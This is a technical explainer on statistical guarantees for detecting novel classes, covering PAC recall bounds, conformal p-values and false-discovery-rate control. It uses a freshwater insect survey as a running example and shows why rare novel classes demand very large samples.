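# Detecting novel classes that are rare, clustered or slow to emerge: which statistical guarantees still hold

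## What does a detection guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A classifier sorts items into a fixed list of classes, which it learns from labelled training data. In use, it also receives some items that belong to none of these classes. Detecting such items is a standard problem in statistics and machine learning, known as open category detection, novelty detection or outlier detection. The usual approach is to train an anomaly detector, which scores how much each item differs from the training data, and to raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Some methods come with a proof that the system will catch most of the novel items, others with a proof that few of its alarms will be false. All of these proofs rest on assumptions about the data, and in practice novel items are often rare, clustered or slow to emerge.

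### The insect survey

The running example comes from *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018). Ecologists identify the insects in freshwater samples to detect changes in the environment, and a classifier can automate this. But the samples typically contain some specimens of species that were absent from the training data. An ordinary classifier assigns each of these to a species it was trained on, which makes the counts wrong, along with the conclusions scientists draw from them. Letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low does not reliably solve this, because confidence only compares the known classes and can be high for an insect that belongs to none of them.

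*AquaMonitor* (Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues, 2025) provides a present-day case from a freshwater monitoring programme in Finland. Its benchmark trains a classifier on 22,882 specimens from 2021, in 128 classes, and tests it on 18,279 specimens from 2022. Of the test specimens, 72 (about 0.4%) belong to 24 classes that do not occur in the 2021 data. We know this share only because taxonomists had already examined every specimen under a microscope, so a survey that relied on the classifier would not have it.

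A *nominal* item comes from a class in the training data, and an *alien* comes from a class absent from it. The *alien fraction*, α, is the share of aliens among the items that arrive in deployment. The detector gives each item an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the item looks less like the nominal data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. *Recall* is the share of aliens that raise an alarm, and the *false positive rate*, f, is the share of nominal items that do. Liu and colleagues consider scientists who want an alarm for 95% of alien insects and who examine every alarm by hand, so each false alarm takes up their time.

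Aliens and nominal items usually overlap in their scores, so lowering τ raises both recall and f. With labelled nominal data, it is easy to set τ for a chosen f. For an f of 1%, τ is the score that 1% of nominal items exceed. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier research had controlled only f, in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, the longer journal version of the 2018 work. Recall is harder to control because nobody has a labelled set of aliens to measure it with.

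### Guaranteeing recall

The way round this is subtraction. The method needs a *reference sample*, which contains only nominal items, and a *mixture sample*, which contains unlabelled items from deployment with an unknown few aliens among them. Write F_0(x) for the share of nominal items that score x or less, F_a(x) for the same share among aliens, and F_m(x) for the share among deployment items as a whole. Since deployment items are a blend of nominal items and aliens,

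F_m(x) = (1 − α) F_0(x) + α F_a(x).

The two samples give estimates of F_m and F_0. Given α, the only unknown left is F_a, and rearranging yields

F_a(x) = [F_m(x) − (1 − α) F_0(x)] / α.

This recovers the aliens' score distribution, F_a, without any identified aliens. For a target recall of 1 − q, where q is the tolerated miss rate, the threshold should be the q quantile of F_a, which is the score that a fraction q of the aliens do not exceed.

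The algorithm of Liu and colleagues does this with observed data. It scores every item in both samples, computes the observed versions of F_0 and F_m, and uses the formula above to estimate F_a from them. It then sets the threshold at the largest score in either sample at which the estimated F_a is at most q, because a higher threshold flags fewer nominal items.

Suppose the mixture sample contains 1,000 specimens, α is 0.10, so that about 100 of them are aliens, and q is 5%. At one candidate threshold, 80% of the reference scores and 724 of the mixture scores lie at or below the threshold. About 720 of those 724 should come from the 900 or so nominal specimens in the mixture. That leaves 4 of the 100 aliens below the threshold, an estimated miss rate of 4%, which is under q, so the candidate passes. At a higher candidate threshold, 90% of the reference scores and 830 of the mixture scores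 lie at or below it. Nominal specimens should account for 810 of those, leaving 20 missed aliens, so the candidate fails. The candidate that passed also flags a fifth of all nominal specimens, which creates a lot of microscope work that the method does not limit.

The example also shows why the amount of data needed rises steeply as α shrinks. The estimate is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, and dividing by α magnifies the noise. The estimated curve can even decrease or fall below zero, which a true distribution never does.

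The formal guarantee is what learning theorists call *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the two samples, the threshold achieves a recall of at least 1 − q − ε. δ is the accepted limit on the chance that recall falls below this bound, and ε is a margin for estimation error that shrinks as the samples grow.

Someone still has to supply α, because the data don't determine it. Liu and colleagues explain in the journal version that even if F_m and F_0 are known perfectly, any value larger than the true α fits equally well, because counting some nominal items as aliens gives a different but valid F_a. An assumed upper bound α′ is enough for the proof if the detector is *admissible*, meaning that F_0(x) ≥ F_m(x) at every x, so that deployment items as a whole tend to score at least as high as nominal ones.

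Setting the bound too high causes false alarms. In the insect example, using α′ = 0.20 when the true value is 0.10 raises the estimated miss rate at the lower candidate from 4% to 42%, so the algorithm has to choose an even lower threshold. Too low a value is worse, because it reduces recall with little warning to the user. With α′ = 0.05, the only warning is that the formula gives negative miss rates at both candidates. The algorithm then sets the threshold at least as high as the upper one and misses a fifth or more of the aliens. A sound bound has to come from domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of part of the deployment stream. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem by Blanchard and colleagues showing that, for a broad class of nominal distributions, no informative upper bound can be derived from the data alone.

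The recall guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but it does not limit false alarms. If the scores carry no information, aliens and nominal items have the same score distribution, so a threshold that catches 95% of the aliens also flags 95% of the nominal items.

### Guaranteeing that few alarms are false

A scientist with limited time may care more about what share of her alarms are false. That share can be high even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose there are 10,000 nominal specimens and 40 aliens, and 1% of nominal specimens exceed the alarm threshold. Even if every alien raises an alarm, about 100 of the 140 alarms, or roughly 71%, are false. The expected share of alarms that are false is called the *false discovery rate* (FDR), and the methods here aim to hold it at or below a chosen level γ.

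They begin by giving each item a *p-value*, which says how surprising the item's score would be if the item were nominal. Conformal methods get the p-value by ranking. In the version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out, a reference sample of c items that played no part in training the detector gives

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the item's) / (c + 1).

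Suppose that 4 of 999 reference scores are at least as high as a specimen's score. Then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the specimen is nominal, its score is drawn in the same way as the other 999 and is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability of a p-value of 0.005 or less is 0.005. This is true whatever the shape of the score distribution and however good the detector is, although a bad detector will not give aliens small p-values.

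With m items to judge at once, the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* turns the p-values into alarms:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with γ × i / m, and find the largest i, call it k, for which the p-value is no greater than that bar.
3. Raise an alarm for the k items with the smallest p-values, or for none if no p-value clears its bar.

With ten items and γ = 0.10, the bars rise from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. Suppose the sorted p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.034, 0.038, and six more above 0.2. The third is above its bar of 0.03, but the fourth is below its bar of 0.04, so k is 4 and the first four items all raise an alarm, including the third. The bars get lower as the number of items grows. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) illustrates the procedure on a mock search over 200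 candidate regions, ten of which contain a signal, also with γ = 0.10. In that search, the bar is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the tenth smallest.

The classical proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all use the same reference sample. If that sample happens to have unusually low scores, every item's p-value will be too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee still holds, because the shared sample creates *positive regression dependence*, a kind of dependence under which the procedure still works. The FDR stays at or below γ times the share of tested items that are nominal.

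That proof covers the plain p-value in the formula above, but not every variant of it. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) builds modified p-values that lack the positive dependence, so it replaces the plain procedure with a more elaborate one. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is a cruder remedy that is valid under any dependence, but it divides γ by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 200 regions, that would cut a level of 0.10 to about 0.017.

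An FDR guarantee does not set a minimum recall, so a system that never raises an alarm meets it with an FDR of zero. The guarantee also holds on average over possible reference samples, whereas a laboratory usually has only one. According to Bates and colleagues, with 100 reference items there is a non-negligible chance that more than 15% of nominal items will get a p-value of 0.1 or less. Their adjusted p-values are valid for a chosen large share of reference samples, which is closer in form to the PAC guarantee on recall, but they have less power to detect outliers.

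### What each proof takes for granted

The recall guarantee needs the following:

- **Independent draws.** Each item in the mixture sample comes independently from one and the same distribution, and likewise for the reference sample. One alien in the net says nothing about whether the next specimen is an alien too.
- **A fixed alien distribution.** Aliens that arrive after calibration come from the same distribution as the aliens in the mixture sample.
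- **A known bound on α.** The value given to the algorithm is at or above the true one, and the detector is admissible.

The formula also assumes that the nominal part of the mixture sample has the same distribution as the reference sample. If the nominal insects have changed since the reference sample was collected, the subtraction leaves that change in the estimate for the aliens.

The false-alarm guarantee asks for less:

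- **Exchangeable nominal items.** The nominal items under test and the items in the reference sample have a joint distribution that stays the same when one reorders them. This suffices for a single p-value. For the FDR, Bates and colleagues assume somewhat more, namely that the nominal test items are independent of each other and of the reference data.

That proof does not depend on α or on a fixed alien distribution. It does require a purely nominal reference sample, which the user needs to have at test time.

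Exchangeability can fail even when no new class is present. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes a conformal test as checking whether a new observation resembles the reference data, and a familiar class can fail that check if the conditions of collection change. The Finnish survey photographs specimens as they sink through a small tank of ethanol. Impiö and colleagues used 91% ethanol for most specimens and 96% for those set aside for DNA sequencing, and the two groups sank at different speeds. A detector could plausibly score a familiar species as unusual if its ethanol concentration differed from that of the reference specimens. The sampled lakes also change between years, and only eight of the 13 sampled in 2022 were in the 2021 data.

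A fixed alien distribution is a strong assumption, because recall is averaged over all kinds of aliens and so depends on their proportions. A detector might never miss a conspicuous alien species but miss a cryptic one half the time. If 90% of the aliens at calibration are conspicuous and the rest are cryptic, the overall miss rate is 5%. If the proportions later reverse, the miss rate rises to 45%, although no new species has appeared. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for an insect survey but not where an adversary chooses the aliens, and they say that adversarial settings need a different form of guarantee.

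A change in α alone, however, does not weaken the recall guarantee once the threshold is fixed, because the miss rate at a threshold τ is F_a(τ), which does not depend on α. If aliens make up 10% of the specimens during calibration and 0.1% the year after, the same threshold catches the same expected share of them, provided that they still come from the same distribution. A smaller share of the alarms will be aliens, since there are fewer aliens to detect and about as many false alarms.

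So the problem with rarity arises at calibration, when the mixture sample must contain enough aliens to estimate their score distribution. At the rate in the Finnish test set, a mixture sample of 1,000 specimens would contain about four aliens, and the algorithm would have to use them to estimate the score that only 5% of aliens fall below.

Clustering and gradual emergence cause different problems. A *burst* is a group of aliens that arrive together from one cause and resemble one another, such as a dozen larvae of one species in one net. Gradual emergence can take two forms. In a *prevalence ramp*, the novel class looks the same throughout while its share rises from zero. In *content drift*, the first novel items closely resemble a known class, and later ones resemble it less.

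| How aliens arrive | Assumption that breaks: recall guarantee | Assumption that breaks: false-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A usable bound on α, and a mixture sample with enough aliens in it | None |
| Clustered | Independent draws | None, if the nominal items remain independent |
| Gradual (prevalence ramp) | Draws from one distribution, if α moves while the mixture sample accumulates | None, if the reference sample stays purely nominal |
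| Gradual (content drift) | A fixed alien distribution | A purely nominal reference sample, if early aliens pass for a known class and enter it |

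## How much data does a recall guarantee need when novel classes are rare?

The recall guarantee comes with a formula for the amount of data it needs. Suppose the reference sample and the mixture sample contain n items each, and the algorithm receives the true α. Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, recall is at least 1 − q − ε if

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

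With ε and δ both at 0.05, everything in front of the last factor comes to about 874. The last factor depends only on α, and it is what makes rare classes so expensive:

| α | Items needed in each sample | Aliens expected in the mixture sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 31,500 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 346,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 3.5 million |

A class that is ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as much data. Ten times as much would keep the number of aliens in the mixture sample the same, so a hundred times as much means about ten times as many aliens.

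At the Finnish rate of about 0.4%, the theorem requires about 218 million specimens in each sample, but the test set has 18,279. Solving the formula for ε with 18,279 specimens gives a margin of about 5.5. Since recall ranges from 0 to 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for a survey of this size.

### Where the 1/α² comes from

The proof starts from an inequality that Pascal Massart published in 1990. Suppose we draw n items from any distribution and plot the share that score x or less, for every x. The probability that this observed curve differs from the true one by more than d anywhere is at most 2 exp(−2nd²). The likely gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

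The algorithm estimates the aliens' curve, F_a, by subtracting (1 − α) F_0 from F_m and dividing by α. If both observed curves are within d of the true ones, the error in F_a can be as large as

d/α + (1 − α) d/α = d (2 − α)/α.

To keep this below ε, d must be at most αε/(2 − α). For α = 1% and ε = 0.05, that limit is about 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points. If aliens are ten times rarer, the limit is about ten times smaller, which explains the factor of a hundred. The logarithm in the theorem comes only from dividing the failure probability δ between the two samples.

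Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only about 37% to n, but improving precision requires much more data because n grows with 1/ε². The sample sizes in the table guarantee a recall of only 90%, because q and ε are both set to 5%. To guarantee 95%, q and ε can total at most 5%. Setting each to 2.5% quadruples the requirement, to 138 million items per sample at α = 1%.

A large mixture sample can't make up for a small reference sample, because the error in the reference curve is also divided by α. Even with an unlimited mixture sample, Massart's inequality requires about 7.2 million reference specimens at α = 1%. These are harder to get than unlabelled insects, since a taxonomist has to confirm each one. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues show that the best split of a fixed total between the two samples approaches half and half as α approaches zero.

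### What happened in the experiments

Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on synthetic data, where they could set α and count every miss. Each nominal item was nine numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. For each alien, they raised three or four of the nine, chosen at random, by three standard deviations. Because the choice varied between aliens, the aliens did not form a tight cluster. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to items that end up alone after few splits. The researchers gave the algorithm the true α, repeated each setting 100 times and measured recall on a separate set of 20,000 aliens.

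With α = 1% and a target recall of 98%, average recall rose from 71.0% at n = 100 to 86.2% at 500, 88.4% at 1,000, 92.0% at 5,000 and 93.2% at 10,000. Even at n = 10,000, the average miss rate was 6.8%, more than three times the tolerated 2%.

At the smallest sample sizes, changing the recall target did not change average recall, which at n = 100 was 0.710 for targets of 98%, 95% and 90%. A mixture sample of 100 contains about one alien, so each additional mixture item below the threshold raises the estimated miss rate by 1/(αn), or 100 percentage points. With steps that large, the estimate cannot distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 10%.

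The errors mostly go in one direction because the algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most q, so a chance dip in the noisy curve far above the correct threshold can pull the choice upwards. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by forcing the estimated curve never to decrease and to stay between 0 and 1, as a real distribution function does. For α = 1% and n = 10,000, the fix raised recall to 0.984, but it also raised the false positive rate from 6.5% to 52%, compared with 3.7% at the ideal threshold. They concluded that the fix did not improve overall performance.

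The results also show that the number of aliens is not the only thing that matters. In each of the following settings the mixture sample contained about 50 aliens, and the target recall was 98%:

| α | n | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 0.920 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.940 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.951 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.970 |

Recall was lowest in the top row, even though the detector had far more nominal training data there than in the bottom row. This is because the 50 aliens had to be inferred from a sample that also contained 4,950 nominal items, and chance variation among those items hid the aliens' effect on the sample.

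Theorem 1 requires far more data than the runs needed to reach the same recall. For each setting, Liu and colleagues found the recall that 95 of the 100 runs achieved, then calculated how large n would have to be for the theorem to guarantee it. With α = 1%, n = 10,000 and a 98% target, 95 runs reached a recall of about 0.86 or more. Guaranteeing that recall would have required 6.4 million items per sample, over 600 times as many as the runs used. At α = 50% the factor was about 45. The theorem's sample sizes are therefore not a good forecast of how much data a survey team will need. Still, 10,000 items were clearly too few at α = 1%, and the Finnish rate is lower than that.

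### When fewer items are enough

The bound is loose partly because Massart's inequality covers the whole curve at once and allows for as much noise at every point as in the middle, where the noise is greatest. The algorithm needs F_a to be accurate only near the threshold, where the noise is smaller because relatively few items score higher.

1. The share of reference items above the threshold has a true value of f. When f is small, its variance is about f/n.
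2. The share of mixture items above the threshold has a true value of about f + α(1 − q), so its variance is about (f + α(1 − q))/n.
3. The difference between the two, divided by α, is the estimated recall, and the estimated miss rate is one minus that. Both have a variance of about (α(1 − q) + 2f)/(α²n).

Setting the standard deviation equal to ε gives

n ≈ (α(1 − q) + 2f) / (α²ε²),

and multiplying by 2.7 turns this into roughly 95% confidence. If f is much larger than α, the term 2f dominates and n still grows as 1/α². If f is far below α, then n ≈ (1 − q)/(αε²), which grows only as 1/α. In that case the mixture sample needs a fixed number of aliens, about 1,000 of them for ε = q = 0.05, however rare they are.

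The table compares the two cases with the theorem. The middle column uses f = 1.4%, the value the ideal threshold gave at 95% recall in the larger synthetic samples.

| α | Theorem 1 | Rough estimate, f = 1.4% | Rough estimate, f near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 410,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 31 million | 1 million |

These approximations carry no guarantee. They look too pessimistic for the synthetic data. With α = 1% and n = 10,000, the formula gives a margin of about 32 percentage points, but the margin in the actual runs was about 10. This is probably because f drops quickly as the threshold rises, from 1.4% at 95% recall to 0.5% at 90%, so there is less noise at the thresholds where a serious miss would happen. Each mixture sample may also have contained exactly 1% aliens. In a real survey, the number of aliens varies by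 chance, which adds to the error.

Few detectors are good enough to benefit fully. The false positive rate f has to be below about half of α, which at the Finnish rate means flagging fewer than 0.2% of nominal specimens while still catching 95% of the aliens. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues report results on six public benchmark data sets with α = 10% and a 95% recall target. On Shuttle, f was 0.2%, and on the other five it ranged from 19% to 79%. At that α, average recall reached the target only on Shuttle and was between 90% and 92% on the others. Covertype fell short even though it had more data than Shuttle (10,000 items per sample against 8,777), and its f was 79%.

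For the Finnish test set, the rough formula gives a margin of about 19 percentage points even for a detector that separates aliens perfectly, assuming the reference sample is the same size as the test set. With f = 1.4%, the margin would be about 55 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the mixture sample as an easier way to get more aliens. Since a later change in α does not affect recall, a team can calibrate on data where aliens are more common. Raising α from 1% to 10% reduces the sample size the theorem requires by a factor of about 110. In an insect survey, this could mean sampling more heavily at sites where ecologists expect unfamiliar species. Enrichment only works if the aliens at those sites have the same score distribution as aliens elsewhere, which is hard to check when nobody has identified them.

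Another option is to accept a lower recall, since a rare class produces few misses in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable in some applications. When missing even one alien is dangerous, they see few options besides collecting more data or tolerating more false alarms.

### Why unlabelled data cannot bound α from above

So far, the algorithm has used the true α. In practice, someone has to supply an upper bound, α′, and it would be convenient to estimate it from the mixture sample. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows how far this is possible.

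A lower bound on the proportion of aliens in the mixture is easy to compute. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of the reference sample and 3% of the mixture sample. Nominal items cannot account for the surplus, so even if the threshold catches every alien, at least (0.03 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 2%, of the mixture must be aliens. Subtracting an allowance for sampling error gives a lower confidence bound that is valid for any distributions. The recall guarantee needs an upper bound, but the lower bound is still a useful check, because an α′ below it is almost certainly too small.

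The first obstacle to an upper bound on α is that if one value fits the data, any larger value fits equally well. Blanchard and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining α as the smallest share of aliens that explains the difference between the two distributions, and they construct an estimator that converges to it as the samples grow. But they also prove that no useful upper confidence bound on α is valid for all distributions. If the nominal distribution has a continuous part, an upper bound with 95% confidence must equal 100% in at least 95% of samples.

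As an extreme example, suppose one nominal insect in a billion has a white spot, and a stream consists entirely of aliens that match the nominal insects except that none has the spot. No part of this stream can be nominal, since any nominal part would include some spotted insects, so α is 100%. Yet a sample of 10,000 from it would look just like 10,000 nominal insects. A method must return an upper bound of 100% to be right about this stream, so it must also return 100% for a stream with no aliens, because the samples look the same.

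A biologist could reasonably dismiss this example as contrived, but doing so assumes something about what aliens look like that the unlabelled data cannot confirm. The same problem affects estimates of α. Blanchard and colleagues show that, for any estimator and any sample size, the average error stays above a fixed constant for some distribution, so no rate of convergence holds universally. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, prove convergence rates, but only by restricting the distributions. The one exception Blanchard and colleagues note to their theorem is that a non-trivial upper bound is possible if items can take only finitely many values.

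Strong assumptions about the scores do not automatically provide the upper bound on the novel share that a recall guarantee needs. *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* assumes that nominal scores follow a known normal distribution and that novelty can only shift scores upwards, but its one-sided interval still bounds the novel share from below. Labeling data is the obvious solution, and *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) calls estimating the novel share α trivial for anyone who can label an unlimited number of randomly chosen items.

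### What it costs to set the bound too high

Without such labels, a cautious user might choose a high α′, and the recall guarantee would still hold. The effect on false alarms is easiest to see with a perfect detector, which scores every alien above every nominal item.

If a mixture sample of 1,000 contains 100 aliens and α′ is set to 20% instead of the true 10%, the algorithm looks for a threshold that catches 95% of 200 aliens, or 190. Only 100 aliens exist, and the other 100 are nominal items with nominal scores. After catching all the real aliens, the algorithm still has to catch 90 of these nominal items, which requires flagging 90% of all nominal items.

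In general, at any threshold within the nominal range the perfect detector misses no aliens, so F_m = (1 − α) F_0. Putting this into the algorithm's formula with α′ in place of α gives an estimated miss rate of F_0 (α′ − α)/α′. The threshold is where this equals q, and since f = 1 − F_0,

f ≈ 1 − qα′/(α′ − α).

This applies once α′ is larger than α/(1 − q). Below that point, a perfect detector causes no false alarms. With q = 0.05, the limit is only about 5% above the true value:

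| α′ relative to α | Nominal items flagged by a perfect detector (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 0% |
| 1.1 times | 45% |
| 1.5 times | 85% |
| 2 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 95% |

Only the ratio of α′ to α matters, which is a problem for rare classes. An α′ of up to 10.5% is harmless if the true α is 10%, but the limit falls to about 0.105% if the true α is 0.1%, and nobody knows the frequency of an undiscovered species that precisely. An ecologist who cautiously assumes 10% when the truth is 0.1% will have to examine about 95% of all nominal specimens.

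When the user supplies a bound, the sample size requirement in Liu and colleagues' proof depends on α′ instead of α. With a true α of 0.1% and an α′ of 10%, the requirement drops from 3.5 billion items per sample to 315,000. The guarantee is valid but useless, because a team could achieve 95% recall with no data by flagging a random 95% of items.

The experiments show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues tested α values of 10%, 20% and 40%, with α′ set 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher than α. In the 2018 version, recall rose by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false positive rate by 1 to 33.6 points. In the 2022 version, which used different sample sizes, recall rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points and the false positive rate by 0 to 24.6 points. Liu and colleagues conclude in both versions that an accurate α is very important.

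The formula can be checked on Shuttle, where the separation is nearly perfect. With α = 10%, q = 5% and α′ = 10.8%, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 17%. The formula predicts about 32%, but it describes very large samples. With 8,777 items, the noise in the estimated curve is about as large as the effect of the wrong α′. The chance dips that reduce recall elsewhere push the threshold back up here, which prevents some false alarms.

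None of these experiments used an α′ more than a tenth above the true value. At α = 0.1%, an overestimate of one percentage point makes α′ eleven times the true value, and by the formula even a perfect detector would then flag more than 94% of nominal items.

### Estimating α instead

Users who have no bound on α can give the algorithm an estimate instead. They lose the formal guarantee, since the estimate may be too low, but the algorithm could still work well in practice. For the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators. Four use the kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest α that leaves a plausible distribution for the aliens. Four more come from a comparison by Lin and Long, and three of these begin by training a random forest to tell the reference sample from the mixture sample. The ninth, which was new, tries values of α in increasing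 order, simulates mixture samples for each one, and stops when the simulated samples deviate from a valid distribution about as much as the real one does.

On the synthetic data, the kernel estimators that worked on the raw features severely overestimated α when both α and the sample were small. ROC and C-ROC, two estimators based on how well a classifier separates the samples, tended to underestimate it. Most estimates improved as the samples grew. Liu and colleagues ran five of the nine estimators on the benchmark data sets. SPY's estimates there were consistently too high, which caused many false alarms. The new method was among the best, except on Covertype with Isolation Forest scores, where it seriously underestimated α. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining an estimator with their algorithm is practical when there is enough data.

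That conclusion covers α = 10%, 20% and 40%, the only values they tested. The new method's grid starts at 0.5% and rises in steps of 0.5%, so the published version cannot return an estimate below 0.5%. If the true α is 0.1%, its smallest possible estimate is five times too high, which would make a perfect detector flag about 94% of nominal items. A finer grid would be easy to program but would not remove sampling noise.

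The same noise affects a newer estimator. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) estimates the known class's share of unlabelled data, which is 1 − α here. It divides the share of unlabelled items that pass a classifier's cut-off by the share of known items that pass it, and chooses the cut-off that minimises an upper confidence bound on this ratio. Its error bounds rest on the same kind of inequality as Theorem 1. They limit the absolute error in α, but the false positive rate depends on the relative error. For a single curve, the inequality requires about 1.8 million items to limit the error to 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. When α is 0.1%, an error of that size can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

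The advice in the 2022 version is to compute three of the estimates, use the new method if they agree, and use C-ROC if they don't. But C-ROC is one of the two methods that tended to give low estimates, and an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

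## Can a false-alarm guarantee still find a handful of novel items?

The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds however few novel items there are. When they are very rare, though, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure often meets the guarantee by raising no alarms.

### The smallest possible p-value

A conformal p-value is a rank among c reference scores, so it cannot be lower than 1/(c + 1), the value an item gets when it outscores the whole reference sample. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure raises k alarms among m items only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most γk/m. Alarms are therefore possible only if 1/(c + 1) ≤ γk/m, which rearranges to

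c + 1 ≥ m/(γk).

Suppose a scientist tests 10,000 specimens, ten of which are aliens, with γ = 0.10. To flag ten items, she needs at least 9,999 reference specimens, because c + 1 must be at least 10,000. If there is only one alien, she needs at least 99,999 to flag it.

These numbers apply to a detector that ranks the aliens above everything else. With 9,999 reference specimens, an alien that scores below just one of them gets a p-value of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. The other nine aliens still have p-values of 0.0001, but nine alarms require p-values of at most 0.00009. The procedure therefore flags nothing, unless a nominal specimen also outscores the whole reference sample and becomes the tenth item with a p-value of 0.0001.

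In the Finnish survey, a team might use half of the 22,882 specimens from 2021 to train a detector and the other half as the reference sample. With γ = 0.10, the procedure would then flag either at least 16 of the 18,279 specimens from 2022 or none. The 72 aliens from that year average only three per class. If only one or two of the unfamiliar species look conspicuous, the procedure will probably flag nothing.

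Testing in smaller batches requires fewer reference specimens. Detecting a lone alien in a batch of 100, for example, takes only 999. But the guarantee then applies to each batch separately. Most batches contain no aliens, and the procedure can raise a false alarm in up to 10% of those. Over 100 batches, that can add up to about ten false alarms, as many as there are aliens to find.

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with p-values from a single nominal sample. Its theory also includes a parameter k, which is a proxy for the number of detectable aliens.

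### Getting below the limit

In the usual method, c excludes the items used to train the detector. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids this split and uses all n nominal items for both training and calibration. In the simplest version, one scoring function is trained on the reference and test items together, using a method that ignores which set each item came from. A nominal test item then plays the same role in training as any reference item, so it is still equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The smallest possible p-value falls to 1/(n + 1). For the Finnish survey, this would reduce the minimum number of alarms from 16 to 8.

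Lee and colleagues mostly use *e-values* instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the item is nominal, so a large one is evidence of novelty. The matching procedure flags k items if the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(γk). It controls the FDR under any dependence between items, so the researchers can choose a different detector for each test item. However, their basic e-values cannot exceed n + 1, so the same limit applies with n in place of c. They also describe a way to boost the e-values, but it compares each item with the same n reference items and does not remove the limit. They report more power than earlier methods, especially when reference data are scarce.

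The method in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* also makes better use of a small reference sample. It looks for unusual relationships between variables, such as a bicycle rental count that is normal overall but odd for the time of day, and uses the test data to estimate what is normal for each condition. The last step still ranks each test item among c reference items, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(c + 1).

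A scientist who knows the nominal distribution can calculate arbitrarily small p-values. According to *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, a test based on a correct model has more power than conformal detection when novelties are sparse, even if the conformal method has a reference sample ten times the size of the test set. Conformal detection needs a reference sample of roughly that size to detect a single novel item at γ = 0.10.

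The model has to be right in the far tail, where there are few data to check it. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) fitted mixtures of normal distributions to nominal data and extrapolated the tail of their scores to set thresholds. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate on new data was 0.01% for one set of network connections with three variables and 1.2% for handwritten digits with 64 variables. An error of that size matters a great deal when aliens are rare.

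### What a fixed threshold does

A threshold with a fixed false positive rate does not go silent when aliens are rare. Instead, the false alarms outnumber the real ones. With R for recall, the share of alarms that are real, known as *precision*, is

αR / (αR + (1 − α)f).

For α = 0.1%, R = 95% and f = 5%, the precision is 0.00095/0.0509, or about 1.9%. Among 10,000 specimens, the threshold flags nine or ten aliens and about 500 nominal specimens. The next table shows the precision for other values at the same recall.

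| α | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. A scientist who examines 510 specimens and finds nearly all ten aliens does about a twentieth of the work of examining all 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time and money each inspection takes.

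If 0.1% of specimens are novel (α = 0.1%) and she wants 90% of her alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f has to be about 0.01%, or one nominal specimen in 9,500. To measure a rate that low, she needs a reference sample of at least about 9,500 specimens, so a fixed threshold has much the same limit as the FDR procedure.

### Noticing aliens without identifying them

So far the goal has been to identify which items are aliens. A scientist may have an easier question, such as whether the stream contains any aliens, or how many. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) treats detecting a sparse signal and finding the items that carry it as separate problems, with different conditions for success.

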